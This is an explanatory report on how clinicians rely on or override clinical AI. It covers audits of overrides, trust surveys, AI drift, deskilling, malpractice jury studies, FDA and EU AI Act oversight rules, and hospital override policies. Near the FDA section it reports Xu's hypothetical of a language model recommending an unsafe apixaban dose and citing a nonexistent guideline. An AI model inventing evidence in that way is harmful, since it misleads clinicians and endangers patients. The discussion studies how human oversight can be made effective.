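| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians withheld a working drug from many of the patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive. They also believed that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out. Those in the first experiment then rated the reliability of the AI's classification, and the average was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". (The second experiment left this question out.)

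Part of the reason is that following the label made it look correct. At the prescribing rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because the drug worked and physicians gave it to more of the first group. To avoid being misled, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, where the drug was useless, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments. Because 70% of treated patients recovered, many physicians may have reported that percentage and ignored the untreated patients. That would explain why the useless drug seemed to work, but not why it seemed to work better in one group.

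It was reasonable for the physicians to keep some belief in the labels, since they knew nothing about the AI's record and may have assumed that somebody had validated it. Each also saw so few patients that the recovery rates in her two groups would typically differ by about 11 points by chance. But a chance difference of that size doesn't justify an average rating of 68 for a drug that did nothing. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the result to real decisions, in which doctors know the patient's history and have more than two options.

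### Why ordinary practice teaches so little

Clinicians at work usually get worse feedback than the physicians in that experiment. A doctor who dismisses a flag from EchoNext and orders no scan will probably never learn whether the patient had heart disease. If she accepts the flag and orders a scan, it shows no disease about one time in four. She therefore learns of the program's false alarms but hardly ever of her own mistaken dismissals, so her experience could convince her that she is right to be sceptical.

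The AI's errors are also too rare for one clinician to find a pattern in them. Suppose a clinician in the running example has 200 cases a year. She and the AI disagree on 52 of them, and the AI is wrong in 16 of those. If the correct answer becomes known in a quarter of cases, she learns of about four disagreements in which the AI was wrong and nine in which she was. Four cases are too few for her to judge whether the AI does badly with patients over 85.

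Treatment also hides mistakes. When a patient recovers on antibiotics after the AI diagnoses bacterial pneumonia, the diagnosis looks right, but a patient with a viral infection would often have recovered too. The same problem arose with the useless drug in the second experiment. To show its clinicians how accurate the AI is, a hospital therefore has to collect the outcomes itself and report them back.

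### An audit of overrides

For each audited case, the hospital records the clinician's first judgment, the AI's output, the final decision and, once it is known, the correct answer. It needs first judgments only for a random sample of cases. It should also keep the AI's confidence score, the software version and any reason the clinician gave for overriding the AI.

The hospital has to establish the correct diagnosis independently of the clinician's final decision, such as from a later scan or a panel of doctors who haven't seen the AI's output. If it assumes the diagnosis in the record is correct, it will count every override as right and overlook every AI error that the clinician accepted. The sample also has to include patients whom both the clinician and the AI cleared, since otherwise nobody will find the diseases that both missed.

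Suppose an audit of 1,000 cases in the running example finds 120 overrides, of which 50 corrected an AI error and 70 replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one. The team got 900 + 50 − 70 = 880 cases right, or 88%, while the AI alone would have got 90%.

| | AI right, clinician's first answer wrong | AI wrong, clinician's first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrode the AI | 70 | 50 |
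| Clinician followed the AI | 110 | 30 |
| **Total** | 180 | 80 |

The clinicians made 70 errors by rejecting the AI's right answers and 30 by accepting its wrong ones. In another 20 cases, both they and the AI were wrong from the start. When they disagreed with the AI, the clinicians kept 62.5% of their own right answers and 39% of their wrong ones. They were therefore 1.6 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, but they needed a ratio of 2.25 to match the AI's accuracy.

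A hospital shouldn't reorganise its wards on this result alone. If overrides were as likely to help as to harm, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 about 8% of the time. With 2,000 cases and the same proportions, the split would be 140 to 100, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

The clinicians' reasons for overriding the AI can show which overrides to keep. Suppose that in 30 of the 120 overrides they named a specific fact missing from the AI's inputs, and 24 of those overrides were right. In the other 90 they wrote something like "clinical judgment", and 26 were right. If they had overridden the AI only when they could name such a fact, the team would have got 900 + 24 − 6 = 918 cases right instead of 880.

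Classifying overrides as right or wrong is too crude for a quantity such as a dose. Researchers instead use a measure called weight on advice, which is how far the clinician moved towards the AI's figure, divided by the gap between the clinician's first figure and the AI's. A doctor who first chose 10 mg, saw the AI recommend 20 mg and prescribed 14 mg gave the advice a weight of 0.4. The hospital can then check whether she gives more weight to the recommendations that turn out to be better.

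Even researchers often measure less than this. In the scoping review, 18 studies recorded what clinicians did. Eight of them measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice.

### Why trust questionnaires tell a different story

Suppose the hospital also asks the same clinicians to rate their trust in the AI from 1 to 7, and the average is 5.5. Despite this seemingly healthy average, they overrode the AI in 46% of disagreements and were usually wrong to do so.

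The two results are compatible because a questionnaire measures a clinician's general impression of the AI, whereas reliance, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, requires distinguishing case by case when to follow it. A clinician can easily think well of a system that agrees with her three-quarters of the time, but her trust affects her decisions only when they disagree. Whether she overrides the AI in those cases also depends on how much she trusts herself. Choudhury and colleagues warn that a clinician may report low trust in a reliable AI because she doubts her ability to use it safely.

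The experiments with the meaningless labels support this explanation. Physicians who liked AI in general tended to rate this AI as more reliable (a correlation of 0.37), but their ratings didn't predict how strongly its labels influenced their prescribing. A hospital relying on the ratings would have learned mostly what its staff thought of AI in general.

A more useful question is "In the next ten disagreements between you and the AI, how many times will it be right?", because the hospital can check the answer. Based on the audit, the answer is about seven. If a clinician says three, she is mistaken, and the hospital can show her the figures. A clinician who says seven but overrides the AI in half of her disagreements already knows the figures. She may think she is better than her colleagues, or have another reason to override, such as fear of blame.

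### From findings to remedies

The same loss of accuracy can have several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. After the audit above, for example, a lecture on the dangers of automation bias would probably add to the 70 wrong overrides.

| What the hospital finds | What it should try first |
|---|---|
| Too many overrides, by staff who underestimate the AI | Show them the AI's local record in disagreements |
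| Too many overrides, by staff who know the AI's record | Require a specific reason, or a second clinician's agreement |
| About the right number of overrides, on the wrong cases | Practice cases with the truth revealed, and a statement of what the AI lacks |
| Wrong answers accepted mainly on one type of case | Teach that weakness, or have clinicians decide those cases |
| The AI less accurate than before | Repair, recalibrate or suspend the AI |
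| Clinicians' first judgments less accurate than before | Regular practice without the AI |

Giving individual clinicians their own results requires a lot of data. If ten clinicians made the 120 overrides, that is 12 each. A clinician whose overrides are right half the time in the long run would still get four or fewer of 12 right about one time in five. The hospital should pool a year or more of results before it tells a clinician that their judgment is poor.

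The hospital should repeat the audit after anything it tries. If clinicians still override the AI wrongly more often than rightly after training and better displays, the remaining option is to change who makes the final decision.

### When the AI changes

An AI's accuracy can drift as patients, equipment or record-keeping change, and an audit of overrides alone can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose the AI in the running example falls from 90% to 85% accuracy, and the clinicians keep the habits that the audit found. With independent errors, they now make 75 right overrides and 66 wrong ones in every 1,000 cases, so the team gets 859 cases right, nine more than the AI alone. The clinicians appear to have improved, but 21 more patients in every 1,000 get a wrong answer. The override rate is also a weak warning sign, because total overrides rise only from 120 to 141, which chance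 could explain.

The hospital therefore has to track the AI's own accuracy. It could check 200 random cases a month and investigate whenever the AI gets 29 or more wrong. An AI that is still 90% accurate would trigger an investigation about once in three years. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, the check would trigger one in about 60% of months, so the hospital would probably notice within two months.

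An update can change the AI overnight. A new version that is right on 92% of cases instead of 90% may correct 50 old errors and introduce 30 new ones. Before switching, the hospital should run the new version on its stored audit cases and read through those it newly gets wrong. (It needs the vendor to announce updates in advance, which is worth putting in the contract.)

Clinicians also have to unlearn what they knew about the old version. At the hospital where the AI was right on only 60% of patients over 85, clinicians gained 20 right answers per 100 such patients by keeping their own answers. If the new version is right on 90% of these patients, clinicians who keep their own answers will lose 10 right answers per 100. After each significant update, clinicians therefore need new accuracy figures and a few new practice cases, even if they have used the system for years.

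### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who work with an AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it for only some patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 percentage points. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

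A loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study wasn't randomised. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from earlier ones. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Since such systems usually raise detection, this suggests that something besides skill had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn.

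The harm from such a loss depends on what the hospital still needs its clinicians to do. If the AI decides every case and is more accurate, weaker unaided skill does little harm until the software fails. If the AI defers hard cases to clinicians, the loss matters a lot, since a seven-point drop in their accuracy would halve the benefit of deferring. Clinicians would also have less reason to override the AI elsewhere. If their accuracy fell from 80% to 74%, they would have to be 3.2 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, instead of 2.25 times.

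Clinicians' first judgments in the audit give an early but imperfect sign of skill loss, because clinicians who know that the AI's answer is coming may try less hard, as perhaps happened in the kidney trial. A hospital should therefore also test its clinicians on some cases where no AI advice will follow.

If the audited hospital switched the AI off for real patients, clinicians would give about eight more wrong answers per 100 cases, because they are right on 88% of cases with the AI and 80% alone. Having clinicians work on past cases without the AI avoids this harm. Because the outcomes of those cases are known, the same session can test clinicians' skill and give them feedback. This works for ECGs, scans and written records. Colonoscopy also depends on how the doctor moves the camera, which can't be practised on a recording, so a hospital would need simulators or some supervised examinations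 without the AI.

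## How liability and regulation push clinicians to follow or override

A doctor who knows that the AI is right in most of their disagreements may still consider the risk of a lawsuit when deciding whether to follow it. In one survey of breast imaging specialists, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than half named fear of being sued as a source of stress. A doctor's legal risk depends on whether she followed the AI and whether it was right.

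| | What happens | What the clinician risks |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, and it was right | The patient gets the right diagnosis | Very little |
| Followed the AI, and it was wrong | She repeats its mistake | A lawsuit in which the AI's agreement is a weak defence |
| Overrode the AI, and it was right | She makes a mistake that the AI had avoided | A lawsuit in which the AI's answer is evidence against her |
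| Overrode the AI, and it was wrong | She catches its error | Very little |

A malpractice case requires an injured patient, so courts see almost only the cases in the two middle rows. When a doctor's bad override goes to trial, nobody weighs it against the same doctor's good overrides, which never reach court.

### What mock jurors decided

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) reported that AI could make doctors who disagree with it more likely to lose a malpractice case. The main evidence is an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They recruited members of the public to act as jurors, of whom 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. Each juror saw one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met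 the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

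When the AI had found the bleed, the radiologist lost about 17 percentage points more often than without AI. When the AI had missed it too, any difference from the result without AI was small enough to be explained by chance. Error rates helped the defence a great deal in the bleed case, but in the cancer case they made a difference of only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be chance.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and gets everything right, which would explain why the error rates mattered. But jurors can reasonably blame a radiologist more for dismissing a warning that is usually correct, and the more accurate the AI is, the less its error rates will help the defence. For example, a cardiologist who had dismissed an EchoNext flag could tell the jury only that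 about one in four of the scans EchoNext prompts finds no heart disease.

The experiment leaves out most of a trial, such as competing expert witnesses and a jury's discussion. The AI was also right every time it disagreed with the radiologist. The percentages therefore apply to doctors already sued over a missed disease, and don't measure how likely a doctor who overrides the AI is to be sued. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents, so nobody can yet compare these results with real verdicts.

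*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same team, tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects jurors' verdicts. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

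Jurors may have sided with radiologists for looking twice rather than for looking before seeing the AI's answer. Either way, the result favours human-first designs, although the trials of medical accuracy found no clear benefit from having clinicians answer first. A hospital that adopted such a design to protect its radiologists in court could end up with slower readings and perhaps a few more wrong overrides.

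### Why another scan feels safest

Fear of a lawsuit doesn't always push a clinician towards the AI's answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the AI is right on 90% of both the sick and the healthy, while clinicians are right on 80% of both. With independent errors, their disagreements look like this:

| | Patients | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI suspects disease | 90 | 18 (20%) |
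| Only the clinician suspects disease | 170 | 8 (5%) |

If a 10% risk is enough to justify a scan, the 90 patients should have one and the 170 shouldn't. But a missed disease can lead to a lawsuit and an unneeded scan rarely does, so a clinician worried about being sued will scan both groups. That is the right decision for the 90, but among the 170 it leads to 162 unneeded scans to find 8 patients with the disease. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

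The AI's all-clear would protect the clinician more if jurors knew how reliable it was. In this example, 10 of 820 all-clears are wrong, or 1.2%, which is close to the error rate that helped radiologists in the bleed case. A patient's lawyer could fairly reply that the risk was 5% when the doctor herself suspected disease. The researchers didn't test a doctor who suspected disease and then deferred to the AI, and jurors might be harsher on her than on a doctor who noticed nothing.

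In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. A liability shield would make it safer for clinicians to accept an AI's all-clear, which would spare some of those 162 patients a scan, but also to accept a wrong answer without thinking. It would be better to protect only clinicians who had followed a sensible procedure.

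### Following the AI away from standard care

Concern about liability used to focus on clinicians who follow AI. In 2020, Asan and colleagues wrote that clinicians would be held responsible if they departed from standard care on an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. On that view, clinicians are legally safest using the AI only when it confirms what they would have done anyway, which wastes most of the benefit of a more accurate system.

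*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults and analysed the responses of 1,356. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version, so the doctor had either accepted bad advice or rejected good advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

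| | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(For German physicians who read about an accepted unusual dose, the paper prints 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

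The older worry was partly right, because members of the public in both countries thought it less reasonable to accept an unusual dose than a standard one. But rejecting the unusual dose gave doctors no clear protection, and doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care received the lowest ratings. German physicians thought accepting either dose was about equally reasonable.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong legal incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care. The direction of the effect has held up, but among Americans the penalty for rejecting the standard dose fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two experiments. The test for whether ratings of the unusual dose were "equivalent" was also loose, since it allowed a gap of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points. All the results come from one scenario about one drug. The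 248 German physicians came from university hospitals, and might judge differently as experts in a real case.

### The American rule on independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than replace it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. EchoNext fails the first condition because it reads ECGs. The exemption matters most for language models that work from written records.

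The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and revised it on 29 January. To meet the last condition, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it and its validation results. The output should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review, and the agency notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that names diagnoses at emergency triage would therefore probably count as a device.

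According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the new version softens the 2022 version's disclosure requirements for developers, and the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against a program just because it gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to name one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

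Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models can't meet the condition because nobody can inspect the calculation behind their output, their citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a confident answer hides how uncertain the model was. On the first point, Xu demands more than the FDA, which asks for a summary of the method, not the model's inner workings. The second point is more serious. Xu imagines an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg, has poor kidney function and needs the blood thinner apixaban. The model recommends the full dose and cites a nonexistent guideline to support it. The drug's label calls for half the dose if a patient meets at least two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three.

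A clinician can catch that mistake by reading the label, even if the model prescribes better than she does on average. So the condition can be met when the recommendation rests on a rule or fact she can look up. It is much harder to meet when the model's advantage comes from weighing a whole record better than she can, because she can read every fact it used and still weigh them wrongly. Explanations also haven't clearly helped clinicians reject wrong answers.

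The exemption is for software whose developer intends clinicians to rely on their own judgment, even if they would be right more often by relying on the AI. It doesn't forbid them to follow the AI, but a company that advertises its program as better than doctors and tells them to defer to it will have trouble claiming the exemption. Such a program should be regulated as a device, because the FDA can then ask for evidence that it is accurate, which is a better safeguard than a review clinicians aren't equipped to carry out.

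### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk.

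The Act warns against relying on AI too much but not against relying on it too little. A hospital could satisfy the wording with a lecture on automation bias, even if its main problem is clinicians overriding the AI when it is right. It would do better to start from the Act's duty to understand the system's capacities, and teach clinicians how well the AI has performed there. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve every output, so deferring to the AI with regular audits may comply with it.

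These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, which include medical devices (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The Act lists emergency triage systems among the stand-alone uses, so a hospital that buys one should check which date applies. The political agreement described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where the medical device rules already impose similar ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time.

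Complying with the Act doesn't settle who pays when a patient is harmed. Xu explains that the EU leaves this mainly to national law and to its revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software. In 2025, the Commission listed a separate AI liability proposal for withdrawal.

### A licence for autonomous AI

Neither a right to review the AI's reasoning nor a duty to oversee it fits a system that decides alone. In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI, even though Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much such systems need doctors.

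If an AI program were licensed, a board could suspend it much as it suspends a doctor, but the program couldn't pay damages. Blaming a clinician who never saw the case would make little sense. The obvious candidates for liability are the company that developed the AI, for its ordinary errors, and the hospital, if it used the program on patients or tasks outside the licence.

Xu suggests a similar division without a licence. The less meaningful human review a system gets, the more liable its developer should be, up to strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. When a clinician has to approve the output, the developer would share the blame if the model invented evidence that she couldn't realistically have checked. In one of Xu's examples, clinicians accept 99% of a triage chatbot's "low-risk" ratings, and Xu counts this towards treating the chatbot as autonomous. But clinicians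 should accept nearly all of a very accurate AI's answers, so a high acceptance rate alone is poor evidence that they have stopped reviewing them.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would also test competence in a way modelled on medical training and on licensure, which the states handle in the US. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

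### Written rules and records

A hospital doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can write down when its clinicians should override the AI, using the results of its own audit. For a program that looks for disease, the rules might be:

- If only the AI suspects disease, the clinician orders the confirming test unless she can name a specific fact that the AI lacked, or a second clinician who hasn't seen either opinion also finds nothing.
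- If only the clinician suspects disease, she orders the test when a specific finding puts the risk above the agreed threshold.
- In groups of patients for whom the audit found clinicians more accurate, her judgment stands.
- In an emergency she acts first and writes down her reason afterwards.

Such rules give a clinician better evidence than her own word that she acted reasonably. They can also hurt the hospital in court if its staff ignore them, so they should be short enough to follow on a busy night.

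Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* advises doctors that insurers want them to record, at the time, why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. The software can avoid discouraging clinicians from accepting good advice by logging agreements automatically and asking for a typed reason only when they override the AI. A reason such as "AI flagged a bleed; same bright area on the March scan, unchanged" takes a few seconds to write.

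The hospital should also keep dated records of the AI's local error rates, since some mock jurors changed their minds when given those figures. It should ask its lawyers which audit records a patient's lawyer could demand, because a count of wrong overrides could help the patient's case. But having no records is hardly safer. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. If a radiologist there dismisses a correct flag without writing down why, the jury will see the AI's mark on the scan and no reason for ignoring it.
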